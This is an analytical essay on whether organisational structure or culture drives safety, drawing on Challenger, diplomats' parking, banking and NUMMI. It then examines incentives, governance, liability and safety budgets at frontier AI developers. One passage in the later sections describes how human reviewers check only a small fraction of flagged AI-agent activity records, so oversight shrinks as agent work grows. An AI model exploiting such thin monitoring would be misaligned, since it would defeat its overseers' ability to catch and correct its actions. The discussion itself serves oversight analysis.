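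Kreps's theory depends on structure in another way. The person in charge can change often, but each one must have a stake in the company's good name. The Texas City refinery had nine plant managers in about ten years, and they probably had little stake in how workers would regard it after they left.

*Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* presents a later theory that companies exist because shared values and customs sometimes organize work more efficiently than detailed contracts. If that is right, culture should matter a good deal for preventing rare accidents, because no contract can list them all.

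### Leaders' beliefs as a cause of structure

Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that culture can also come first and shape the structure. *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) draws on his observations of a dozen or more entrepreneurs. One, who had built a large chain of supermarkets and department stores, believed that ownership belonged in the family, so he gave no stock even to lieutenants who had been with the company for most of its life. He also made managers compete for jobs and favored his relatives. Some of his best managers left, which puzzled him but did not change his mind.

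Another founder, who ran a manufacturing company, thought ideas were reliable only after a group had argued about them. He delayed decisions he already agreed with until everyone involved had debated them, and he tolerated insubordination if it led to a better result. He also had strict rules about bad news. Managers who went over budget could renegotiate, but he publicly scolded any who had not warned him, whatever the cause of the overrun. His beliefs still showed in the company's hiring and office layout many years later.

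*Organizational Culture and Leadership, 5th Edition* (Schein and Schein, 2016) describes a leader who believes in teamwork and might therefore introduce team incentives and rewards. An outsider who studied only the incentives would conclude that they had produced the teamwork.

Hopkins cites Schein approvingly because both think leaders create a culture through what they measure, control and reward. They differ about where leaders' priorities come from. Hopkins emphasizes outside pressure, but the supermarket founder kept his rule about stock even when he lost good managers over it. He was able to because his family held all the voting shares. Schein noted that founders can insist on a policy, such as no layoffs, that a hired manager would find hard to defend to the owners. A leader's beliefs therefore probably have the most influence when ownership protects the leader from outside pressure.

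Schein's cases are illustrations, and he chose and interpreted them himself. One describes a founder of financial companies who hired managers, left them alone, and had little influence on the cultures that developed.

### Challenger and the engineers who followed the rules

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is hard to explain by incentives alone. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. A presidential commission concluded that NASA's managers had gone ahead because of schedule pressure and had broken rules about passing safety concerns to their superiors.

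The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this account when she began studying the accident. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she describes how she gave it up in the thirteenth month. She had examined the three most controversial rule violations in depth and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage. At NASA, a launch constraint meant that a part needed an extra review before each flight, and the waiver recorded that engineers had done it.

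Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Again and again, a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, and engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analyzed it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. The next successful flight seemed to prove them right, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging later damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

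The engineers reached these conclusions together with managers, without being forced to, and those who opposed the final launch had helped write the earlier assessments. Most flights had no O-ring damage. When damage occurred, the engineers could usually find a local cause and fix it, and several flights without damage might follow. Strong words had also lost their effect. One engineer warned of "catastrophe" in 1985, but NASA officially used that term to classify the failure of more than 700 shuttle parts.

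*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) concludes that people at NASA made a mistake and did not knowingly do wrong. If so, heavier penalties for taking risks would have done little good, because the engineers did not think they were taking an unacceptable risk.

But much of Vaughan's explanation is structural. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget, so the agency promised frequent, economical flights to keep its funding. Concern about the schedule discouraged the engineers from stopping flights for lengthy tests. Outside reviewers depended on the engineers' group for information, and issues argued for a day at the lowest level of review were presented at the top in ten minutes and two pages.

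One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank in the ocean, whereas damaged O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". Cost influenced what he paid attention to, but he did not consciously decide to trade safety for money. Vaughan writes that production pressure worked "at a prerational level". Her evidence counts against the idea that people at NASA calculated and accepted the danger, but it fits the idea that incentives affected which dangers they examined.

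Perrow replied in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had mistaken the use of power for culture. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA managers strongly challenged Thiokol's advice not to launch, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Thiokol wanted to keep a valuable customer, and its engineers had no power to stop the launch.

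Vaughan explains the same evening differently. Thiokol's engineers rushed because costly launch preparations would begin at midnight, and they sent out charts without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' argument. People at NASA expected engineers to prove a point with numbers, and they gave little weight to worries that lacked good numbers.

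Vaughan's account better explains the years before the accident, when managers had no need to overrule the engineers because both groups agreed. The night before the accident, they disagreed and the people with authority won, which fits Perrow's account better. We can't tell from either account whether engineers with plenty of time and money would have accepted the same damage, because NASA had no such group for comparison.

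Vaughan later found that NASA had gradually come to accept the foam strikes that led to the loss of Columbia, much as it had accepted the warning signs before Challenger. A few bad managers are unlikely to explain both accidents, which were 17 years apart. But the recurrence doesn't show whether culture or budget was the cause, since both can persist after the staff change.

### Diplomats with free parking

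A better test of culture would remove formal penalties for everyone and see whether people still behave differently from one another. This happened by accident in New York City, where legal immunity let diplomats at the United Nations ignore parking tickets until late 2002. In about five years, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million in fines.

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the unpaid parking tickets of diplomats from 149 countries. Nearly all the missions were within a mile of the United Nations, so diplomats faced much the same shortage of parking. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141. Diplomats from Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries had none. Using existing surveys of how corrupt each country was, Fisman and Miguel estimated that a mission from a country like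 Norway would have about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets than one of the same size from a country like Nigeria. The link between corruption and unpaid tickets remained when they controlled for national income, and when they counted only late-night tickets far from the United Nations, which were unlikely to come from work trips.

In October 2002 the city gained the power to remove diplomatic license plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and unpaid violations fell by more than 98 percent. Enforcement therefore made a difference of more than fiftyfold, compared with about fivefold for the difference in norms between a very corrupt country and a very clean one.

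The diplomats' norms also weakened without enforcement. Unpaid tickets increased the longer a diplomat stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a low level.

Fisman and Miguel found little sign that home governments punished some of the diplomats, which would have made their incentives unequal. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about the issue, and diplomats who got many tickets early on did not leave New York sooner. The corruption surveys explain only part of the pattern. Their simple correlation with tickets per diplomat was 0.18, and Kuwait, the worst offender, scored as less corrupt than average.

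Illegal parking is unusually easy to police because an officer can see the car and read its plate, whereas a skipped pipe inspection may go unnoticed for years. The 98 percent fall is therefore a poor guide to how well enforcement could reduce hidden hazards, and norms may matter more where enforcement is weak.

Fisman and Miguel also cite Andrea Ichino and Giovanni Maggi's study of a large Italian bank, where the region an employee came from predicted absence and misconduct. This setting is closer to that of most companies, because the employees all worked for the same firm.

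### Bankers and coin tosses

In 2014, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal published an experiment in *Nature* that came close to holding incentives fixed. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times and report the results online. Each winning toss could earn about $20, and nobody could check the reports. Beforehand, half of the employees answered questions about their jobs at the bank, and the rest about everyday matters such as watching television.

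The employees who had answered questions about everyday life reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2 percent. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and offered both the same money, so neither pay nor hiring explains the difference. They concluded that the culture of banking encouraged dishonesty.

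The result was statistically fragile. With about 640 tosses in each group, the gap of 6.6 percentage points is only about 2.4 times its standard error, even if we treat every toss as independent. In a larger study of bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, reported in 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo did not find that reminding bankers of their jobs made them significantly more dishonest.

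The original result may still be right despite the failed replication, since norms may differ between banks. But the original study is not reliable evidence about bankers in general. Even if its result is sound, the culture it revealed might be a product of pay, because questions about work could remind bankers of the bonuses they compete for.

### Safety climate and injuries

Evidence about safety itself is easier to find but harder to interpret. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, points out that airlines fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards, but in 1995 the risk to a passenger ranged from 1 in 260,000 at the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million at the best, a 42-fold difference. Reason attributes most of this difference to safety culture, but the figures don't measure culture. Airlines also differ in money, regulators, airports and pilots' workloads,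 so Reason is attributing to culture whatever he thought these factors could not explain.

Other researchers measure safety climate, which is how much priority a group's members think their managers give to safety. In a study published in 2000, Dov Zohar surveyed 53 work groups at one manufacturing company. The groups had different climates despite working under the same company policies. Those with better climates had fewer minor injuries over the next five months, even after Zohar accounted for how risky their jobs were.

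This comes close to the test of two crews with the same formal arrangements. The important difference between the groups was how their supervisors behaved, which the company's formal rules did not determine. Whether that difference counts as culture or structure depends on whether the company judged the supervisors by different standards in practice.

Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin surveyed hospital staff in Australia and linked their answers to accidents over five years. In groups with a better safety climate, people later became more motivated to work safely, and more motivated people later reported safer behavior. Groups whose behavior improved then had fewer accidents. This order fits the idea that climate affects safety, though another factor, such as heavy workloads, could have influenced every step.

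In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that a group's safety climate was more closely linked to accidents and injuries than any other factor they examined, including workers' personalities. But injuries can also change the climate. A crew that has just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate its managers lower on safety, which would produce a correlation even if climate had no effect on injuries.

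Jeremy Beus and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in 2010 and found that past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. The link from climate to later injuries was also weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. A single survey therefore exaggerates the effect of climate on injuries, though climate may still have some effect.

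Beus and colleagues found that the most reliable predictor of injuries was workers' perception of their managers' commitment to safety. That perception may be accurate. If workers rate their managers poorly because the company has cut the maintenance budget, the survey has detected a structural problem. Hopkins cites similar research, in which workers' perceptions of management commitment affected behavior and accident rates more than national values did, to argue that companies can override a national culture. They probably can, but the research compares one set of shared beliefs with another, so it does not show that structure matters more than culture.

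### The same workers under a new system

The car plant NUMMI is probably the best-known example in favor of structure. General Motors closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of poor quality and bitter disputes with the workforce. Two years later it reopened the plant as a joint venture with Toyota, which ran it. Most of the early workers had worked at the old plant and belonged to the same union.

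Paul Adler, who studied the plant, reported in 1993 that absenteeism had fallen from over 20 percent to 3 or 4 percent, and that productivity had roughly doubled by 1986. Toyota had organized workers into small teams, given them a say in how to do each job, and let anyone pull a cord to stop the line when they saw a problem. Management promised to avoid layoffs except in dire circumstances. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, later concluded that the workers had changed their behavior first and their attitudes afterward, as Hopkins would expect.

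The case shows that the old workers could do good work, but it can't isolate the effect of structure. The plant had new managers, a new car and Japanese trainers, so Toyota brought in much of its own culture along with its system. The plant had also been closed for about two years, and some former employees never came back. All of this could have made the workforce more cooperative.

General Motors also had trouble spreading the new system to its other plants, even though its managers could see how NUMMI worked. According to Itoh, the economists Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson argue that companies often fail to copy good practices for the reason Kreps identified, a lack of shared understanding. For example, a cord that stops the line doesn't help if workers expect to get in trouble for pulling it.

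Most of the evidence from NUMMI is about productivity and quality, and a production system that catches faults in cars does not necessarily protect workers. In 1993, California's safety regulator cited the plant for neglecting physical strain on workers while introducing a new model.

### Reports that nobody answers

NUMMI changed its structure and much of its culture at once. BP's workshops at Texas City, which were meant to turn the refinery into a high-reliability organization, tried to change only the culture, with no money for acting on what staff reported. In the model of the silent crew, the lack of money is like cutting the value of a report from 6q to zero. The drawbacks of reporting then outweigh its value, however many colleagues also report.

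Hopkins gives no figures for how many reports the staff made or how quickly they stopped reporting. Workers at Texas City already had reasons to distrust management, and staff at a more trusted company might have kept reporting longer. The program shows that staff keep reporting only if management responds, but a company could respond and still get few reports.

British Airways did more to support reporting. It told crews that it would discipline them over a reported incident only if no reasonable person would have acted as they did. It kept human-factors questionnaires confidential and regularly told management about the issues crews raised in them. Safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. According to Reason, the number in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995, which makes it less likely that reports rose because dangerous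 incidents had become more common.

Nearly everything on this list is a formal arrangement, and Reason thinks companies can build a safety culture from such practical measures. But the reports also depended on trust. Managers of aviation reporting programs warned that punishing a single person for a report could stop others from reporting. People would no longer believe the written policy, even though it had not changed.

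Zohar published a better-controlled test in 2002. Researchers asked workers how often their supervisors talked to them about safety, then gave the supervisors weekly feedback, which their managers also saw. These supervisors began to talk about safety more, while those in comparison groups did not. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores changed. This small structural change seems to have affected both climate and injuries. However, the study covered everyday hazards, so it can't show whether the same feedback would prevent explosions.

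### A fine that made parents later

A structural change can also weaken a norm that was already working. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late to collect their children, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

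At the six centers with a fine, late arrivals rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level. There was no such rise at the other centers. The six centers dropped the fine about twelve weeks later, but parents kept arriving late about as often as they had while it was in force.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine led them to see the teacher's time as a service they could buy, and removing the fine did not bring the guilt back. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the center would refuse to keep their child. They could have inferred from the small fine that the consequences were mild. This second explanation fits Kreps's point about contracts that leave some terms unstated, and it requires no change in anyone's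 values.

Both explanations depend on the size of the fine. It was less than 1 percent of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a fine of several hundred shekels would surely have brought most parents in on time. Diplomats in New York stopped leaving tickets unpaid when they faced losing their license plates.

A small penalty for breaking a safety rule may therefore lead to more violations. A bonus for reporting hazards could do similar harm if staff begin to see reporting as extra work that the company should pay for. Canceling the bonus might then leave fewer reports than before it was introduced.

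### Which version of the claim survives

Structure cannot be the only cause of safety culture. Diplomats with the same immunity behaved very differently from one another, and so did work groups under the same company policies in Zohar's survey. Fining parents for late pickup at day care also made lateness more common, which is hard to explain unless an unwritten expectation had been keeping many of them on time.

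It is still unclear whether structure is a larger cause than culture. Enforcement affected parking much more than norms did, but the city went from no penalty to a severe one for an offense that anyone could see. In Haifa, a small fine increased the behavior it was meant to reduce. The answer therefore depends on the size of the structural change and how easily someone can check compliance. No study here compares the effects of structure and culture on the hidden hazards that lead to major accidents.

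The most defensible claim about structure is that managers can change it more readily than the other causes. New York changed the diplomats' behavior within months, and Zohar's feedback changed supervisors' behavior. Neither had to change anyone's values first. But the people with authority have to want the change, and they may refuse it even when the existing arrangement is hurting them, as Schein's supermarket founder did.

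Managers can still get some use out of persuasion if they first find out whether a worker would gain or lose by reporting a hazard in a crew where everyone else did too. If the worker would lose, the company has to change the burden of reporting or the response to reports before a campaign can have a lasting effect. If the worker would gain, the crew may be silent only because each member expects the others to be, and a campaign might be enough.

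## Pay, ownership and liability at frontier AI developers

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticize it. OpenAI, a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models), pays its staff largely in equity. Its exit papers asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned by staying long enough. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox. At least one researcher had refused to sign, despite expecting to lose most of their family's wealth.

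OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power, some signed by Altman. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise. It later said that former staff could join its share sales on the same terms as current staff. Shares in a private company are otherwise hard to sell.

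OpenAI never used its power to take away vested equity, but that is a weak defense. In the model of the silent crew, the threat of losing that equity makes speaking up far more costly, and if the threat keeps employees silent, the company never has to carry it out.

### What the developers pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million for 2025, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.4 million, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL News, *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. Most of this pay was stock and options. Their salaries doubled in July 2026 to $1.4 million each.

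Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each cofounder also received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units (promises of future shares) in February 2026. The units become shares in quarterly installments over several years if Anthropic has gone public and the holder still works there, and neither condition concerns safety.

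These grants are small compared with what the founders already own. Each of the seven co-founders has between 231 million and 244 million shares. Investors paid $83 a share in the public offering (Krudy 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), so each stake was worth about $19 billion to $20 billion.

The other developers disclose less about the people who run their AI work:

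- **OpenAI** is still private. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, but OpenAI does not publish current terms for its leaders. Staff receive equity and can sometimes sell it. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.
- **Google DeepMind** belongs to Alphabet, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made $10.9 million in 2025, most of it for personal security. If the change in value of his unvested shares is included, the figure is $213.9 million. Alphabet does not report the pay of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind.
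- **Meta** pays Mark Zuckerberg a salary of $1, since his wealth comes from the shares he already owns. Most staff get restricted stock units as well as salary and a bonus. The company does not publish the individual packages with which it has recruited AI researchers.
- **xAI** became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX paid Musk $54,080 in 2025, then granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares that depend on very ambitious targets.

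These companies do not publish how they reward research managers, so any of them could have a safety bonus without outsiders knowing. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in cybersecurity, which suggests that such a bonus is at least possible.

### What the owners can enforce

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes five classes of stock that separate voting rights from financial rights.

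| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
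| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October 2026: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees can choose and remove most of Anthropic's directors, but they do not run the company or set its strategy.

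The trust's power also has limits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. The founders' special share lapses only after their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

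Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors because the trust controls the board. According to KSL News' *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

People harmed by an AI model cannot enforce the public benefit duty, because Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue over it. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also defer to directors who were informed and had no personal interest in the decision. In practice, the duty protects directors who choose to give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so.

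OpenAI's main business has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since October 2025. OpenAI said at the time that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the equity and could appoint and remove every director. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI accepted that directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. This is stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, which has directors balance the public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others affected by the company. The attorneys general can enforce the agreements, but they can also agree to change them. A critic quoted by Fortune said it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked for changes should its structure hinder a stock market listing.

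Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations controlled by their founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. These founders could accept lower profits for the sake of safety without being voted out, but nobody could force them to. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, which Google rejected in 2021. xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, so such a commitment may last only as long as the owners want it to.

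Investors without votes can still apply pressure through contracts, because a founder who cannot be outvoted may still need their money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published documents.

### Whose rewards are convex

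The studies of executive pay and risk measured things like debt, workplace violations and pollution, so extending their findings to decisions about AI is an inference. But the published terms do show who would gain from greater variability.

Musk's new awards are the clearest case. KSL News reports that SpaceX promised him shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars. Gerut values the two awards at $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets all the goals. An award like this pays nothing whether the result is solid but unspectacular or ruinous. However, Musk also has an enormous ordinary shareholding to lose, which gives him a reason to avoid ruin.

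The OpenAI Foundation also has a convex payoff. Under the 2025 restructuring, it receives additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits, which for the earliest investors were 100 times their money. A cap makes a gamble less attractive because the owner doesn't receive any gains above it. The Foundation exists to serve a charitable mission and may ignore its financial interest, but the new terms make that harder.

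Anthropic's founders have surprisingly little convexity in their personal pay. Each can now exercise 2,185,400 options, equal to less than 1 percent of their shareholding, so they have very high delta and hardly any vega. A recent employee whose options have a strike price close to the current share price would have proportionally much more vega.

This could change if the company's fixed commitments grow large compared with its value. In the earlier example, a company worth 100 owed 90, and greater variability benefited its shareholders at the creditors' expense. If it had owed only 30, the shareholders would have gained nothing, because the company could have repaid the debt even in the bad outcome.

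Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of commitments in November 2026, mostly for computing. About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and about $448 billion by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai. About $214 billion of the total comes with termination rights or conditions that must be met first.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If quarterly revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would take in about $289 billion by the end of 2030, roughly $159 billion less than it has committed to spend. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion, and the offering raised $81 billion. Together, these would cover the shortfall but leave only about $53 billion for more than four years of wages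 and other costs, so Anthropic's spending commitments in effect commit it to growing.

These commitments differ from debt because Anthropic gets computing power in return, which it could probably resell, and the partners may renegotiate. But part of the financing is debt. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the balance each quarter, so $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

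The valuation of $1.5 trillion is probably far higher than it would be if investors expected trouble, and the shares behave much like any other shares. If demand for AI fell sharply while the developer still had bills to pay, shareholders might have little left to lose, and a rushed release might look like the best chance of recovery. Akey and Appel found that limited liability increased pollution mostly at financially weak subsidiaries, which suggests that a developer in financial trouble would deserve closer attention than one doing well.

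### Pledges, motives and reputation

Money probably does not motivate these leaders the way it motivates a typical executive. All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity in the company. The pledge is not legally binding, but even a founder who kept it would have about $4 billion at the offering price, and another billion would hardly change that person's life.

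The pledge may not make them more cautious, though. A philanthropist who plans to buy malaria nets may value the tenth billion dollars almost as much as the ninth, and would then be more willing to take a financial risk than someone who planned to keep the money. They would presumably also care about harm to outsiders, unlike the manager in the earlier example. The effect on safety depends on whether the founder thinks the company's success is itself good for the world.

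The founders will also keep control of the company after giving the money away. Together they own about 10 percent of Anthropic and would own about 2 percent after fulfilling their pledges, but their special share would still carry 50.1 percent of general votes. This protects them from shareholders who want faster growth, but it also means that financial losses would do little to discipline them.

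Many staff chose this work because they worry about AI, and the researcher who refused OpenAI's exit terms was willing to lose money over that concern. But NASA's engineers also cared about safety, and some wanted the launch as much as their managers did. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Employees who believe that a safer company has to win can easily see a delay as a safety risk.

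A scandal would also be expensive. Anthropic sells to large businesses that could switch to a competitor, and OpenAI abandoned its exit terms for departing employees within days of bad publicity. Concern for reputation therefore constrains conduct that outsiders can discover, but it does less to prevent hidden hazards. BP had a reputation to protect, yet it left a faulty level transmitter unrepaired at its Texas City refinery.

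### Who would pay for a disaster

The United States has no general federal law on liability for harm caused by AI. Injured people mostly rely on state law, and usually have to show that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. Courts are still deciding how far a chatbot counts as a product. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the European Union, new rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects even if the maker was not careless.

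It may be harder to prove that a developer's model caused a harm than to prove that the harm occurred. If a criminal used a model to help make a weapon, the developer could argue that the criminal was responsible, or that the same help was available elsewhere. There is also no settled standard of proper care in training a frontier model, so Shavell's reassuring result about negligence may not apply.

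Insurance covers only a small part of the risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Federal law requires nuclear plant operators to insure against a catastrophe, but it doesn't require AI developers to do so.

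The large developers can pay for most accidents from their own funds. The Deepwater Horizon disaster cost BP about $65 billion, and Anthropic's cash after its offering would have covered that three times over. Alphabet, which earns more than $100 billion a year, could pay even more. The main doubt about liability for harm on this scale is whether courts would make them pay.

Anthropic could not, however, cover the harm from a pandemic. At $10 million per death, somewhat less than US regulators typically use to value a life, its roughly $212 billion in cash would compensate for about 21,000 deaths. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, more than ten times Anthropic's value at its offering. Victims could not collect that value either, because the share price would collapse once investors learned that Anthropic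 was responsible. Every developer is judgment-proof for harms as large as the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic warns investors about in its filing.

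## Release schedules and safety budgets at AI developers

Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent harms it could never pay for. Any further effort to prevent them depends on the time, staff and computing power the developer gives to safety work, all of which it could use to build and sell models instead. The three boundaries in Rasmussen's model of drift (financial failure, overwork and unsafe work) all have rough counterparts at an AI company.

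### Money, workload and unsafe release

A developer with large spending commitments can run out of money, but it would probably lose its market position first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that spent a few extra months on testing could therefore lose its lead.

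The workload boundary is easiest to see at Anthropic, where AI agents now do much of the work and people check it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

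Safety monitoring can also weaken if human review doesn't keep pace with the work of AI agents. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. That may be enough if the software ranks the records well. But if the agents' work doubles and people still review 50 records, the share they check halves, even though no one has decided to be less careful.

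On a ferry, Rasmussen's safety boundary mostly stays put while working habits move toward it. An AI developer's boundary of unsafe release also moves, because each new model can do more harm if something goes wrong. A company could therefore keep its test routine the same and still end up closer to an accident. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier.

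Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Over four years, it promised to give this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

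Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing 20 percent. One said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year.

The phrase "secured to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises 20 percent of them to safety, and its total then triples every year. The company could keep its promise by providing 20 units, even as they shrank to about 7 percent of the total after one year and 2 percent after two.

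In the summer of 2024, Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". This much broader category could include product filters and routine tests that OpenAI would have run anyway. A company can meet such a target partly by relabeling existing work, so the target does little to protect a research team's share of computing resources when a product team wants the same chips.

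### What safety work gets now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is not comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a promised share of a different total. One week also can't show a trend, and a single large training run could change the percentage a lot.

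According to IT之家, Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the percentage understates the effort. This is a fair point, since a researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses almost no computing power. Measuring the percentage every month would still be informative, because a steady fall would need an explanation.

Staffing figures are scarcer. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of very advanced AI and around 16 remained. The count depends on whose work qualifies as safety work, and some people may have left more because they disagreed with management than because the company decided to shrink the group. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wrote that Anthropic was moving a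 significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

### Time to test a model

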